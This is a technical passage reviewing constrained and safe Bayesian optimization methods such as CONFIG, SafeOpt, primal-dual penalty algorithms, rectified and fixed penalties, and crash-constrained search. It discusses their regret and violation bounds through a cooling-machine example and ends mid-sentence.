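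A larger β makes SafeOpt more conservative, but it lets CONFIG try more settings, because more of them count as possibly safe. An engineer who raises β in CONFIG as a precaution will probably get more violations. If β is too small, though, CONFIG may exclude the best setting too early.

### From one violation to the total

Like SafeOpt's proof, the argument assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f and g lie within their bounds at every setting in every round. The formula for β is also the same, except that δ/(N + 1) replaces δ because the failure probability is split equally among f and the N constraints.

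The upper bound on g is 2βσ_g above the lower bound, and the lower bound at the chosen setting x_t is at most zero. So

g(x_t) ≤ l_g(x_t) + 2βσ_g(x_t) ≤ 2βσ_g(x_t)

CONFIG can therefore make a large violation only where the model is very uncertain, and a query there reduces the uncertainty.

Regret has a similar limit. The best safe setting x* always passes the test, since l_g(x*) ≤ g(x*) ≤ 0. CONFIG chose x_t over x*, so l_f(x_t) can't be higher than l_f(x*). This gives

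f(x_t) ≤ l_f(x_t) + 2βσ_f(x_t) ≤ l_f(x*) + 2βσ_f(x_t) ≤ f(x*) + 2βσ_f(x_t)

The regret of each query is thus at most 2βσ_f(x_t). This bound also holds when only positive regret counts, so a machine's low power use while overheating can't offset poor results elsewhere. Optimism helps here because SafeOpt's safe set may never include x*.

What remains is to add up the standard deviations. A measurement at a setting with standard deviation σ yields ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) of information, where s² is the model's noise variance. All T measurements together can yield at most the information gain γ_T, which limits the sum of the σ² to a multiple of γ_T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of the σ. If the prior standard deviation is at most 1, the exact result is

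Σ σ(x_t) ≤ √(4(T + 2)γ_T)

Multiplying by 2β gives the bound on positive cumulative violation:

Σ [g(x_t)]+ ≤ 4β √((T + 2)γ_T)

The bound on total violation is of order β√(Tγ_T), and cumulative regret has the same bound with the β and γ_T of f. With noisy readings, β grows like √γ_T, so both bounds are of order γ_T√T, as in the bound of Guo and colleagues. For the squared exponential kernel and d set-points, this is (ln T)^(d+1) √T, so each extra set-point multiplies the expression by ln T, about 9 when T is 10,000.

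If the average regret and violation are small, at least one query must have had small values of both. CONFIG's convergence guarantee follows from this, but it doesn't identify that query, which may also be slightly unsafe. An operator who needs a safe final setting has to check for one separately.

### What the bound means for a short run

Suppose the norm of g is at most 3 and the readings are exact. Then β = 3 is a valid choice, and g can never exceed 3, measured in prior standard deviations. A search that violated the constraint by the full 3 units at every query would reach a total of 3T. The bound compares with this worst case as follows, for plausible values of the information gain:

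| Queries T | Information gain γ_T | Bound on total violation | Worst possible total | Bound per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 383 | 300 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1,471 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5,367 | 30,000 | 0.54 |

Like the bound of Guo and colleagues, this one is useless for 100 queries because it is higher than the worst possible total violation. It becomes informative only when T is larger than about 16γ_T, or 162 queries if the information gain γ_T is 10. Changing β doesn't help, because the worst case is also proportional to β.

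On the cooling machine, one unit is 10 degrees. Even after 10,000 queries, which would take about three weeks at 180 seconds each, the bound allows an average excess of 5.4 degrees.

Total violation in real runs can be much smaller than this bound, which has to cover the least favourable function and sequence of queries. For the next query, the largest violation possible under the model is μ_g + βσ_g at the chosen setting. CONFIG does not use this number when it picks a query, whereas VABO's admission test compares a similar number with the remaining budget.

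### Sharper bounds without noise

The bound for long runs improves when measurements are exact and the kernel is squared exponential. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that the sum of the standard deviations then stays below a constant however long the run. The paper considers only optimization without constraints, but its result holds for any sequence of queries, including CONFIG's. Since β equals the norm bound B when measurements are exact, CONFIG's total violation is at most 2B times that constant, regardless of T.

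The Matérn kernel, which suits rougher functions, has a smoothness parameter ν. The sum again stays below a constant if ν is larger than the number of set-points. With three set-points and ν = 5/2, the sum grows like T^(1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. CONFIG's original bound for noisy readings grows like T^(7/8) for the same values.

This result is of little use for short runs. Iwazaki's proof treats the standard deviation as 1 at every query in an initial phase, whose length depends on the kernel and the number of set-points. The bound on each violation in that phase is therefore 2B, twice the largest violation possible. The result also requires exact readings, which a simulator may provide but a real thermometer won't.

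Iwazaki cites an earlier lower bound showing that, with noisy readings and the squared exponential kernel, worst-case cumulative regret must grow at least as fast as √(T (ln T)^(d/2)). This also applies to CONFIG, because an unconstrained problem is equivalent to one whose constraint always holds. CONFIG's regret bound is larger only by powers of ln T, so better analysis cannot remove the √T.

These lower bounds apply to regret, not violation. A lower bound on violation alone would be zero, because a search that never leaves a safe seed never violates the constraint. A useful bound would give the least violation possible for a search that finds the best safe setting from any starting point.

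### Declaring a problem infeasible

Sometimes no setting meets the limit, perhaps because the operator set it too low for hot weather. CONFIG can detect this in step 2, but SafeOpt can't because it assumes a safe seed.

If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ every safe setting always has a lower bound of at most zero, so CONFIG never declares a feasible problem infeasible.

Suppose the smallest value of g is some ε above zero. As long as CONFIG continues, its chosen setting has a lower bound of at most zero and an upper bound of at least ε, so the width between them, 2βσ_g, is at least ε at every query. Over T queries, these widths sum to at least Tε. But the sum can't exceed 4β√((T + 2)γ_T), which grows more slowly, so CONFIG must eventually stop. Solving for T gives a limit of about 16β²γ_T/ε² queries.

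With β = 3, an information gain of 20 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 288,000 queries. In tests on 50 infeasible problems with ε = 0.1 on a similar scale, CONFIG declared infeasibility every time, after 16.3 queries on average. The limit is very loose for these problems, which is some reason to expect that the violation bound is loose too.

The formal result only covers cases where a single constraint is impossible to satisfy by itself. A cooling machine might meet its temperature limit at some settings and its pressure limit at others, but never both at once. Neither lower bound is then above zero everywhere, so the test in step 2 can fail to detect that the problem is infeasible. But if step 3 finds no setting that passes every test, the same argument about x* shows that it is.

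A poorly fitted model can also cause a false alarm. If its length scale is too long, it may predict from a few hot readings that the whole range is unsafe. The CONFIG paper lists this as a limitation. An operator should check the model's fit before giving up on a machine.

### CONFIG's experiments

The main comparison used 48 problems drawn at random from a Gaussian process, with 100 queries each. SafeOpt had almost no violations, but its cumulative regret grew almost linearly with the number of queries because it could get stuck near its seed. The method of Zhou and Ji had low regret, but its total violation grew almost linearly, as did that of a fixed-penalty method when the penalty was too small. CONFIG performed about as well as constrained expected improvement on both measures.

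That last result is a little disappointing, because constrained expected improvement has no limit on violations, yet CONFIG, which has a theoretical bound, did not clearly produce fewer here. *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* also does not compare CONFIG with any method that has a violation budget, such as VABO or XsF, so it is unknown whether CONFIG finds better settings than they do for the same amount of violation.

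The other tests used a score called constrained regret, the smallest sum of positive regret and violation at any single query so far. A method can therefore score well by finding one good setting, regardless of its violations at other queries. On six two-dimensional test problems, CONFIG usually reached a low score at least as quickly as the other methods. SafeOpt beat it on two problems where the best setting lay in the same safe region as the starting point and CONFIG spent queries exploring elsewhere.

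In a simulated building, the methods tuned a heating controller's gain, its daytime temperature and the time it switched from night to day. They sought to save energy while keeping the average deviation from the desired temperature below a threshold. Each query simulated one day. CONFIG found its best setting within 15 queries and performed comparably to constrained expected improvement, while SafeOpt explored too cautiously to find an equally good setting.

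The first of two further tests in *CONFIG* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) had two variables between −10 and 10, and a setting was safe if the cosine of their sum was at most −0.6. The safe settings form six parallel strips with wider unsafe strips between them, so a search that makes only safe queries can hardly leave the strip where it starts. CONFIG found the global optimum within 20 queries from all 30 starting points. SafeOpt could get stuck, and constrained expected improvement sometimes missed the optimum even after 30 queries.

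The second test was a simulated chemical reactor with limits on two substances left in its output. CONFIG and constrained expected improvement both found a near-optimal setting within 20 queries. The comparison left out SafeOpt because nobody knew a safe setting beforehand.

These are all simulations with at most three variables, and in most of them a violation did no harm. Xu and colleagues recommend CONFIG for constraints that are not critical for safety. That seems right, because its rule doesn't limit the size of the first few violations.

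### What is now known about constrained expected improvement

The CONFIG papers describe constrained expected improvement as a popular method without an optimality guarantee. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since proved one in *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement*. For the squared exponential kernel, the method's simple regret after t queries is of order (ln t)^((d+1)/2)/√t, so it tends to zero. The same rate holds with high probability if f and g are random draws from Gaussian processes.

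The proof assumes exact readings and at least one safe setting among the initial samples. The second assumption is necessary because expected improvement compares each candidate with the best safe result so far. In practice, users can start with another rule that looks only for a safe setting.

The result limits neither violations nor cumulative regret, because simple regret depends only on the best safe query.

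The constant in the bound can also be very large. It includes a factor of 1/Φ(−B), where B is the norm bound on g. This factor is about 6 for B = 1 and about 740 for B = 3. It arises because the model may underestimate the probability that the best safe setting is feasible, putting it as low as Φ(−B). The method then discounts that setting's score and may leave it untried for a long time. CONFIG avoids this factor because it doesn't discount the score of a setting that might be safe.

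### Several objectives

Some problems have more than one objective, such as low power use and low noise. The usual goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of safe results that can't be improved in one objective without getting worse in another. Hypervolume measures progress by the size of a region bounded by a chosen reference point. The region contains every outcome that some result already found matches or beats on all objectives.

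*Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends CONFIG's rule to this case with an algorithm called COMBOO. In each round, COMBOO picks a random weighting of the objectives, combines their optimistic bounds into one score, and queries the best-scoring setting that might satisfy every constraint. It also checks for infeasibility by testing all constraints together, so it can detect the conflict between temperature and pressure.

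Li and colleagues prove that COMBOO's positive cumulative violation of each constraint is of order √(γ_T T ln T). This bound grows more slowly than CONFIG's γ_T√T for most kernels, but its proof assumes the functions are random draws from the model, which allows a β of order √(ln T). CONFIG's proof covers any fixed function with a bounded norm.

One of their tests searched 906 molecules for drug candidates, with minimum thresholds on three properties. COMBOO found good candidates quickly, but its violations kept accumulating. MESMOC, a competing method, had almost no violations because it estimated feasibility more pessimistically, but its hypervolume grew more slowly. Li and colleagues consider COMBOO's trade-off favourable, and their combined score supports this view on the practical problems. However, that score again uses the best single round, so someone who has to pay for every failed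 molecule might prefer MESMOC.

### Many set-points

CONFIG's bounds become very weak when there are many set-points, and searching the whole range takes too many queries. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts an optimistic search to a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box grows after repeated improvements and shrinks after repeated failures, including unsafe queries.

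Their algorithm, HDSafeBO, also lets the user choose α, the minimum probability of feasibility that a query must have. At α = 0.13%, the admission test matches CONFIG's with β = 3, and at 99.87% it matches SafeOpt's. Values in between give tests of intermediate strictness. The bound on expected total violation contains the factor 1 − α, so raising α from 10% to 40% lowers the bound by a third.

On test functions with 1,000 variables, HDSafeBO found better settings than CONFIG, with fewer unsafe queries and less total violation. SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. HDSafeBO also compressed the 1,000 variables to 50 before searching, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the box or the stricter admission test.

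Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, give up the global guarantee for a local one that scales better with the number of variables. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which direction improves a mixture of performance and constraint violation, then takes a small step that way. They prove that these steps approach a point that satisfies the constraints and cannot be improved by any small change. The error grows only polynomially with the number of variables, whereas the regret bounds of global methods typically grow exponentially.

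The result covers only the settings reached by these steps. Between steps, Jing and colleagues make extra queries to learn the local slopes and choose them without regard to safety, so their proof does not limit the total violation over all queries. The search may also end at a local optimum far from the best safe setting.

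## Adaptive penalties and constraints that hold on average

CONFIG rejects a setting once its lower bound on g is above zero. A softer approach leaves every setting available and penalizes each one in proportion to g. If the penalty weight is too low, the search can still gain by violating the constraint, and if it is too high, the search favors larger safety margins over better performance. Primal-dual optimization adjusts the weight during the run.

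In a simple example, a machine has two settings and f is a reward to maximize. The fast setting has a reward of 1 and g = +1, so it breaks the limit by one unit. The slow setting has a reward of 0 and g = −1. With a penalty of φ per unit of g, the score f − φg is 1 − φ for the fast setting and φ for the slow one. The optimizer starts with φ = 0. Each time, it picks the setting with the higher score, then raises φ by 0.04 after a fast run or lowers it by 0.04 after a slow run. The machine runs fast 13 times, which brings φ to 0.52. One slow run lowers it to 0.48, and from then on the two settings alternate.

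The "primal" step chooses the setting, and the "dual" step changes the penalty weight. The weight settles around 0.5, where the two scores are equal. This value is the Lagrange multiplier, the extra reward from permitting one more unit of g.

### The algorithm of Zhou and Ji

In practice, f and g are unknown, so Zhou and Ji replace them with estimates from Gaussian processes. Their algorithm, CKB (constrained kernelized bandits), also maximizes f. The user supplies bounds B and G on the norms of f and g, a maximum price ρ and a step parameter V. The price starts at zero, and each round goes as follows:

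1. Form an estimate f_t of the reward and an estimate g_t of the constraint at every setting.
2. Clip f_t to the range from −B to B, and g_t to the range from −G to G. The true functions can't leave these ranges.
3. Query the setting x_t with the highest value of f_t(x) − φ_t g_t(x).
4. Add g_t(x_t)/V to the price. If the result is below 0 or above ρ, use 0 or ρ instead.
5. Update both models with the new readings.

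The simplest version, CKB-UCB, uses the upper confidence bound for f and the lower one for g, so it is optimistic about both. Another version uses Thompson sampling, which takes a random function drawn from the model as the estimate. A third, CKB-Rand, adds a random multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, with the same multiple at every setting. Zhou and Ji prove that a method of forming estimates works if the estimates usually stay close to the true functions and have some minimum chance of being optimistic at the best policy.

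Step 4 uses the estimate of g rather than the measured value, so the penalty weight responds to violations only after the model's estimates reflect them. If the model predicts an excess of 1 degree with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and CKB-UCB uses a β of 3, the lower bound is −2 degrees. The penalty weight therefore falls, even if the machine then overheats.

CKB does not require a safe set. Its computing time per round grows linearly with the number of candidate settings, while the computing time of StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, grows quadratically.

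### Slater's condition

The proof requires Slater's condition, which holds when some probability distribution over settings is safe on average by a margin δ > 0, meaning that the average of g under that distribution is at most −δ.

Zhou and Ji write that this doesn't necessarily require a safe setting to exist. That is true with several constraints but not with one, because the average of a single constraint can only be −δ or lower if at least one setting has a g that low. With two constraints, one setting of the cooling machine might be 3 units under the temperature limit and 1 unit over the pressure limit, and another the reverse. Alternating between them gives an average of −1 on both constraints, although every run breaks one of them.

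Unlike SafeOpt, CKB doesn't require a known set of safe settings. But the user must know δ, or a lower bound on it, because the theorem requires ρ ≥ 4B/δ. Guo and colleagues object that this margin is usually unknown in practice. Overestimating it may make the maximum penalty ρ too low to deter violations, while underestimating it worsens the regret bound.

### The bounds and why they hold

With V = G√T/ρ, the regret and net violation of CKB-UCB are both of order γ_T√T with high probability, if B, G and δ are fixed. The regret bound also contains a term of order ρG√T from learning the right penalty weight. Zhou and Ji measure regret against the best mixture that is safe on average. In the two-setting example, this mixture yields 0.5 per query, while the best safe setting yields 0.

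The proof rests on one inequality, which holds for every fixed price φ between 0 and ρ:

regret + φ · Σ g(x_t) ≤ learning error + Vφ²/2 + TG²/(2V)

The learning error is the sum of 2βσ_f(x_t) plus φ times the sum of 2βσ_g(x_t). It has this size because the optimistic score of the chosen query is at least as high as the score of the best mixture. The other two terms arise because the algorithm has to find the penalty weight in small steps instead of knowing it from the start.

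Setting φ = 0 gives the regret bound. The violation bound uses φ = ρ. Regret can be negative because violations can earn extra reward, but Slater's condition limits this extra reward to 2B/δ per unit of net violation. Since ρ is at least twice this limit, at least half of the penalty remains after subtracting the extra reward. The net violation is therefore at most 2/ρ times the right-hand side.

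For example, let B = G = 1, δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, with exact readings and an information gain of 20. Then ρ is 20, V is 5, and the bound on net violation is about 4,000, which is less than the worst possible total of 10,000 but still allows an average excess of 0.4.

### Slack and zero violation

Zhou and Ji can lower the violation bound by adding a slack ε to the dual step, so that the dual variable changes by (g_t(x_t) + ε)/V. This in effect tightens the constraint by ε. Over T rounds, the net total of g_t(x_t) is εT lower than the net total of g_t(x_t) + ε. If the latter is of order √T, a slack that shrinks like 1/√T can reduce the bound to a constant or to zero, ignoring the information gain.

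The stricter limit adds at most 2BTε/δ to the regret. Replacing a share ε/δ of the best mixture with the mixture from Slater's condition produces a mixture that meets the stricter limit and loses at most 2B on each query in the replaced share. With B = 1, δ = 0.2, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the additional regret is at most 5,000, a quarter of the largest regret possible.

The actual loss of reward can be much smaller. If the slow setting had g = −0.2 instead of −1, the best mixture would use the fast setting one time in six. A slack of 0.05 would reduce this to one time in eight and lose about 417 units of reward over 10,000 queries.

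But slack doesn't guarantee zero violation in a run of this length. The theory allows a slack of at most δ/2, here 0.1, which lowers the bound only from about 4,000 to about 3,000. Even if the information gain stayed at 20, guaranteeing zero violation would require more than 150,000 queries.

### Violations that never stop

In the two-setting example, the machine breaks its limit every second time for as long as it runs. Better knowledge of f and g wouldn't change this, because alternating between the settings is the best policy when only the average matters. Most of CONFIG's violations, by contrast, come from learning f and g.

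Each query changes φ by g/V, so φ also tracks the net total of g. For T = 10,000 and B = G = δ = 1, the theorem sets V to 25, which gives the step of 0.04. A final φ of 0.48 therefore means a net violation of 12, although the machine has broken its limit 5,006 times. With a slack of 0.05, the net violation reaches zero after about 250 queries, but the machine still breaks its limit in about 47.5% of all queries.

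This may explain why the positive cumulative violation of Zhou and Ji's method grew almost linearly in *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*.

Alternating also makes it hard to choose a final setting. The last query in the example is either unsafe or worth nothing, so the operator would have to keep alternating. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where primal-dual training produces policies that satisfy the constraints on average over time, but none of them is optimal on its own.

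Even stricter measures can fail to count such violations when the strategy is randomized. In the 2026 work of Bollini and colleagues, the algorithm picks a probability distribution over actions in each round, and the round counts as safe if the distribution's expected cost is within the limit. Choosing between the fast and slow settings by a fair coin toss would count as safe in every round, and the positive cumulative violation would be zero, although about half the runs would break the limit. Their guarantee of safety in every round therefore limits expected costs but doesn't rule out individual unsafe actions.

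Their algorithm for this stricter case, DEBORA-H, mixes an optimistic strategy with one known to be safe by some margin. Its regret is of order √T, like that of their algorithm for soft constraints. Bollini and colleagues note that requiring safety in every round makes regret scale inversely with the margin, and that no algorithm can avoid this. Allowing violations of order √T removes this factor.

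### Results from Zhou and Ji's tests

Zhou and Ji compared three versions of CKB with two strictly safe methods, StageOpt and SGP-UCB. The first test used random functions on 100 settings, with 50 runs of 10,000 queries each. All the methods had a net violation of zero, and CKB's regret was similar to or lower than that of the strictly safe methods. CKB made at most five unsafe queries in 10,000.

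The second test was to find the brightest of 41 light sensors in an office. A sensor was unsafe if its average reading was less than half the maximum. CKB-UCB made no unsafe queries, while CKB-Rand averaged 38 in 1,000. The third test used the prices of 29 stocks, whose noise is more extreme than the theory allows. CKB-UCB averaged 47 unsafe queries in 10,000 and CKB-Rand averaged 21, and both had much lower regret than the strictly safe methods.

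These counts are low, but neither test shows how often CKB breaks a limit when doing so improves performance, as it does in the two-setting example. In the sensor test, the constraint requires a high reward, so the brightest sensor is automatically safe and the search gains nothing by returning to an unsafe one. The few violations in the first test suggest that the best policy there was close to a single safe setting.

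### Conditions that change over time

Constraints on averages suit machines that work in changing conditions. A data centre may have to limit the average number of delayed requests, which may be easy at night and hard during the day because demand changes. *Primal-Dual Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Control System Online Optimization with Time-Average Constraints* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to such cases. Its algorithm, PDCBO, minimizes f and, like VACBO, observes the context, such as the weather, before each query. It then picks the setting with the lowest optimistic estimate of f plus penalty in that context. The penalty weight carries over from one context to the next, so a safe margin on an easy day can offset a violation on a hard one.

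Xu and colleagues compare each query with the best safe setting for its context, and the contexts may come in any order. They require Slater's condition to hold in every context with the same margin ξ, so easy contexts can't make up for one in which no setting is safe. With the right slack and a high initial penalty, they prove that, with high probability, the net violation is exactly zero at the end of the run and regret is still of order γ_T√T.

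Their proof treats the penalty weight as a queue, which grows when the estimated constraint value plus slack is positive and shrinks when it is negative. If the queue gets too long, the penalty dominates the score and forces the queue to shrink. Zhou and Ji warn that this kind of argument can fail because the queue length and the estimate of g depend on the same past data. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming throughout that all the confidence bounds hold, which is true with high probability.

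The theorem only applies to very long runs. With one constraint, norms of 1, exact readings, a margin of 0.2 and an information gain of 20, it requires about 310,000 queries. At 180 seconds each, those queries would take the cooling machine almost two years. For practical use, Xu and colleagues suggest a small slack or none, which gives up the formal guarantee of zero violation.

Xu and colleagues tested PDCBO on 50 random problems with one setting to tune, one random context variable and 500 queries. PDCBO kept the running total of g below zero with high confidence. Safe Bayesian optimization also met the average limit, but its cumulative regret was about 62% higher than PDCBO's. Constrained expected improvement had almost linear regret and often failed to meet the average limit. Unsafe queries can lower regret, which may account for part of PDCBO's lead over the safe method. They don't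 report how many of PDCBO's queries were unsafe or how large the violations were.

The second test used the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard simulated chemical process. The algorithms adjusted a feed rate and the temperature to maximize profit while product and raw material prices varied randomly by up to 20% around their normal values. The mass fractions of two substances left in the output had to stay below 12% and 8%. Over 300 queries and 50 price sequences, PDCBO earned the most and met both limits on average. Safe optimization earned less, and constrained expected improvement earned little and severely violated the second limit.

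Whether the average is the right measure depends on what happens to the output. A clean batch dilutes an impure one if all the output flows into one large tank, but not if each batch goes to a different customer.

Mishra, Xu and colleagues adapted the method to online advertising in 2025. Their version divides users into groups, fits separate models of ad performance and constraints to each group, and adjusts penalties so that the constraints hold on average over time. They tested it on a social network with a billion users.

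### Penalties that only rise

An optimizer can rule out offsetting by charging only for the positive part of g. Guo and colleagues do this in RPOL, which maximizes

u_f(x) − Q_t [l_g(x)]+

where u_f is the upper bound on the reward, l_g is the lower bound on the constraint and Q_t is the penalty. After each query, they add the positive part of the measured g to Q_t, and then raise the result to √t if it is lower. The penalty can never fall, so safe queries earn no credit. They call this a rectified penalty.

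The two-setting example shows the effect of this change. The values in the table are for the case where f and g are known and the machine makes 10,000 queries.

| Method | Unsafe queries | Sum of g | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 5,006 | +12 | 5,006 |
| Primal-dual, slack 0.05 | about 4,760 | about −490 | about 4,760 |
| Rectified penalty | at most 1 | −9,998 or lower | at most 1 |

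RPOL's initial penalty of 1 makes the two settings equally good. If the machine runs fast once, the penalty rises to 2 and RPOL never chooses the fast setting again. This avoids thousands of violations but loses half a unit of reward per query. That loss would be pointless if the constraint limits energy use, but it may well be worth it if the constraint keeps a compressor from overheating.

RPOL doesn't need Slater's condition. As in CONFIG's proof, the best safe setting x* always passes the test on the lower bound, so it has no penalty. RPOL chose x_t over x*, so the penalty at x_t can't exceed the gap between the optimistic reward at x_t and f(x*), which is at most 2βσ_f(x_t) + 2B. Dividing this bound by the penalty weight, which is at least √t, and summing over all queries leaves at most 4B√T from the constant 2B. The remaining terms are learning errors, which completes the γ_T√T bound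 on positive cumulative violation.

Guo and colleagues call their estimate of g pessimistic, but it is the same lower bound that CONFIG uses, and it is optimistic about safety. As the penalty grows, RPOL behaves increasingly like CONFIG, because the penalty rules out settings that are almost certainly unsafe. Even a large penalty does not keep RPOL from choosing settings that only might be unsafe.

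In the experiments, RPOL had lower regret and lower positive violation than both CONFIG and CKB-UCB. It also outperformed them when results arrived 15 queries late on average and when the functions changed during the run. All these tests used variations of one two-dimensional problem, so they provide limited evidence. The problem is hard in its original form because the safe settings form two small, separate regions that cover about 2% of the search range.

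RPOL's bound improves on those of earlier penalty methods. In *A Bayesian Approach for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Long-term Constraints*, Shi and Eryilmaz used a class of penalty functions when the constraint readings are exact. According to Guo and colleagues, this method's bound on net violation is of order T^(3/4). For 10,000 queries, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100.

### Fixed penalties

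The penalty doesn't have to change if it is large enough from the start. Lu and Paulson, in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Equality and Inequality Constraints*, minimize the lower bound on f plus a fixed weight w times the positive part of the lower bound on g. They rely on the penalty being exact, which means that the penalized problem has the same best settings as the constrained problem.

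This holds when w exceeds the largest performance gain per unit of violation that any unsafe setting has over the best safe one. In the two-setting example, the fast setting gains one unit of reward for one unit of violation, so any weight above 1 works.

The penalty also has to be proportional to the violation. Suppose each degree above the limit saves the cooling machine 10 W. With a penalty of 20 W per degree, exceeding the limit always adds more than it saves. With a penalty of 100 W per squared degree, the best choice is to exceed the limit by 0.05 degrees, because the square of a small violation is tiny. A higher weight reduces this excess but never removes it.

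*A Framework for Nonlinearly-Constrained Gradient-Enhanced Local Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tested quadratic penalties and found that their performance depends heavily on the acquisition function. Almost every run that used the penalty with expected improvement got stuck well short of an accurate solution, but the penalty with a confidence bound did better than weighting by feasibility probability.

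The right weight is hard to know in advance. For smooth problems, *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the simple condition that the weight must exceed the Lagrange multiplier. But this only ensures that each local optimum of the constrained problem is still a local optimum once the penalty is added, so a distant unsafe setting may still offer a larger gain per unit of violation. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) derives a sufficient condition from the model's initial confidence bounds. It is difficult to meet early in a run, because the bounds still allow for a possibly safe setting that is much better than the best one known to be safe.

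Lu and Paulson prove that the sum of regret and weighted violation grows more slowly than T if the functions are random draws from the model. Guo and colleagues object that this bound doesn't limit regret and violation separately. The objection is fair if the weight might be too low, since good performance at unsafe settings could then offset the violations there. If the weight is at least twice the threshold, better performance can cancel at most half of each penalty, so the bound also limits the positive cumulative violation.

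Penalties make most sense when the constraint is entirely unknown. If part of it follows from known equations, such as a mass balance, the optimizer can enforce that part exactly. In *Exploiting Separability in Multi-Scale Grey-Box Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on distillation and heat-exchanger problems with small safe regions, an optimizer that did this had over 100,000 times lower regret than one that used penalties.

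## Evaluations that crash and return no measurement

Most of the methods so far, including XsF and VABO, rely on measurements from queries that violate a constraint. Some trials end too early to provide any. When a walking robot falls, a reaction yields no product, or a simulation diverges, the optimizer learns only that the setting failed.

A crash constraint is a limit whose violation makes the evaluation crash. A crash returns neither f nor g, so violations can be measured only by the number and rate of crashes. Stenger and colleagues treat crash constraints as a separate class from constrained and safe optimization, and they complain that earlier reviews typically overlooked or conflated such distinctions.

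Suppose the cooling machine has a protective switch that shuts it down when the gas exceeds an unknown temperature. After a shutdown, the operator has no settled reading of power or temperature but still has to give the optimizer some result.

### Ignoring a crash or inventing a result

Leaving the crash out of the data is the worst choice when settings vary continuously. The model doesn't change, so the acquisition function has its maximum at the same setting, and the machine crashes there again. In *Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds* (2023), Iwazaki, Takeno and colleagues saw two standard methods get stuck on one failed point this way. In *Anubis* (2025), Hickman, Tom and colleagues found that on four test functions, 63% to 94% of queries failed when the search ignored failures, compared with 28% to 56% for random sampling.

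A common remedy is to record a fixed bad result for every crash, but the number is hard to choose. Suppose the model gives power a prior mean of 500 W and a standard deviation of 20 W, the best run so far used 480 W, and a crash is recorded as 700 W. At a setting whose power has a correlation of 0.5 with the power at the crashed setting, the crash alone moves the prediction to 600 W with a standard deviation of 17 W. The best result of 480 W is then almost seven standard deviations below the prediction, so the search will avoid the setting even if it is safe and efficient. If the crash is recorded as 500 W instead, the predicted mean doesn't change, and the crash does little to steer the search away.

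Substituting the worst successful result so far is less arbitrary. If that result is 520 W, the prediction at the same setting is 510 W, and an improvement is only 1.7 standard deviations away. The value adapts as results come in and needs no tuning. But it is a weak deterrent early on, because after a single success the worst result is also the best. It still distorts the model of f, because the optimizer treats an invented number as a measurement.

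Sometimes the data recorded before the crash are useful. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) cites several walking robots whose reward was the distance covered before falling. This reward works because a robot that falls later has usually walked better. Scoring the cooling machine on its data before the crash would fail badly if the objective were total energy use, since a machine that shuts down after 20 seconds has used hardly any. In other trials, the data before the crash are too scarce or corrupted to use.

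### Predicting where crashes happen

Using a classifier removes the need to invent results for crashed runs. The classifier estimates the probability of success from runs labeled "success" or "failure", and the optimizer multiplies the expected improvement by that probability, as in constrained expected improvement. The model of f can then use only the successful runs.

The usual choice is a Gaussian process classifier. It puts a Gaussian process on a hidden function and passes the function's values through an S-shaped curve to turn them into probabilities. Labels are not normally distributed, so the formulas for the mean and variance no longer apply exactly, and the result has to be approximated.

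Success or failure labels contain little information. A run that ended 20 degrees below the switching temperature and one that ended 1 degree below it both count as successes, although the second nearly failed. Iwazaki and colleagues also object that standard classifiers assume the same setting can succeed on one trial and fail on the next, which is wrong for a deterministic failure. They add that failures may have several hidden causes, which one smooth hidden function may represent poorly.

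The F-GP-UCB algorithm has no model of failure. It excludes a zone around every failed setting and queries the remaining setting with the highest upper confidence bound on f, the function it maximizes. The zones shrink as the run goes on, because a small safe region may be hidden between failures. With d set-points scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the recommended radius after t queries is θ·t^(−1/(2d)). If the zones cover the whole search range, the algorithm halves θ until they don't.

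This rule limits the number of crashes, because no two failed settings can be closer together than the current radius. With two set-points and θ fixed at 0.5, the radius after 100 queries is 0.16, and at most 49 points that far apart fit into the range. After 1,000 queries, the limit is 144. For a fixed θ, the limit grows like √t, so the share of failed queries tends to zero.

Iwazaki and colleagues used this to prove the first regret bound for optimization with crashes. They assume every setting within distance η of the best one is safe. The search may exclude the best setting until the radius falls below η. With θ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, this takes up to about 10,000 queries for two set-points and a million for three.

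The method did better than this in practice. Over 20 runs each, it had the lowest regret on a test function with several small, isolated safe regions and on a simulated search for quasicrystals with low thermal conductivity. On a problem whose safe region was a simple ball, a classifier designed for deterministic failures did better. That fits the paper's argument, because one smooth function describes a ball well.

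When failures are random, as with a synthesis that works only on some days, a single failure is weak evidence against a setting. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures* (Iwazaki, Tanabe and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this case whose average regret provably tends to zero. It also gave a second algorithm that performs better in practice.

### Combining readings with crashes

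The cooling machine returns a temperature when a run succeeds. Marco and colleagues designed a model, called a Gaussian process for classified regression, that uses both these readings and the record of which runs crashed. Marco also developed XsF.

Here a run succeeds when g(x) ≤ c, where the threshold c is unknown. A success has the label l = 1 and returns a noisy reading y of g. A failure has the label l = 0 and returns no reading. The likelihood of one result, given the true value g at that setting, is

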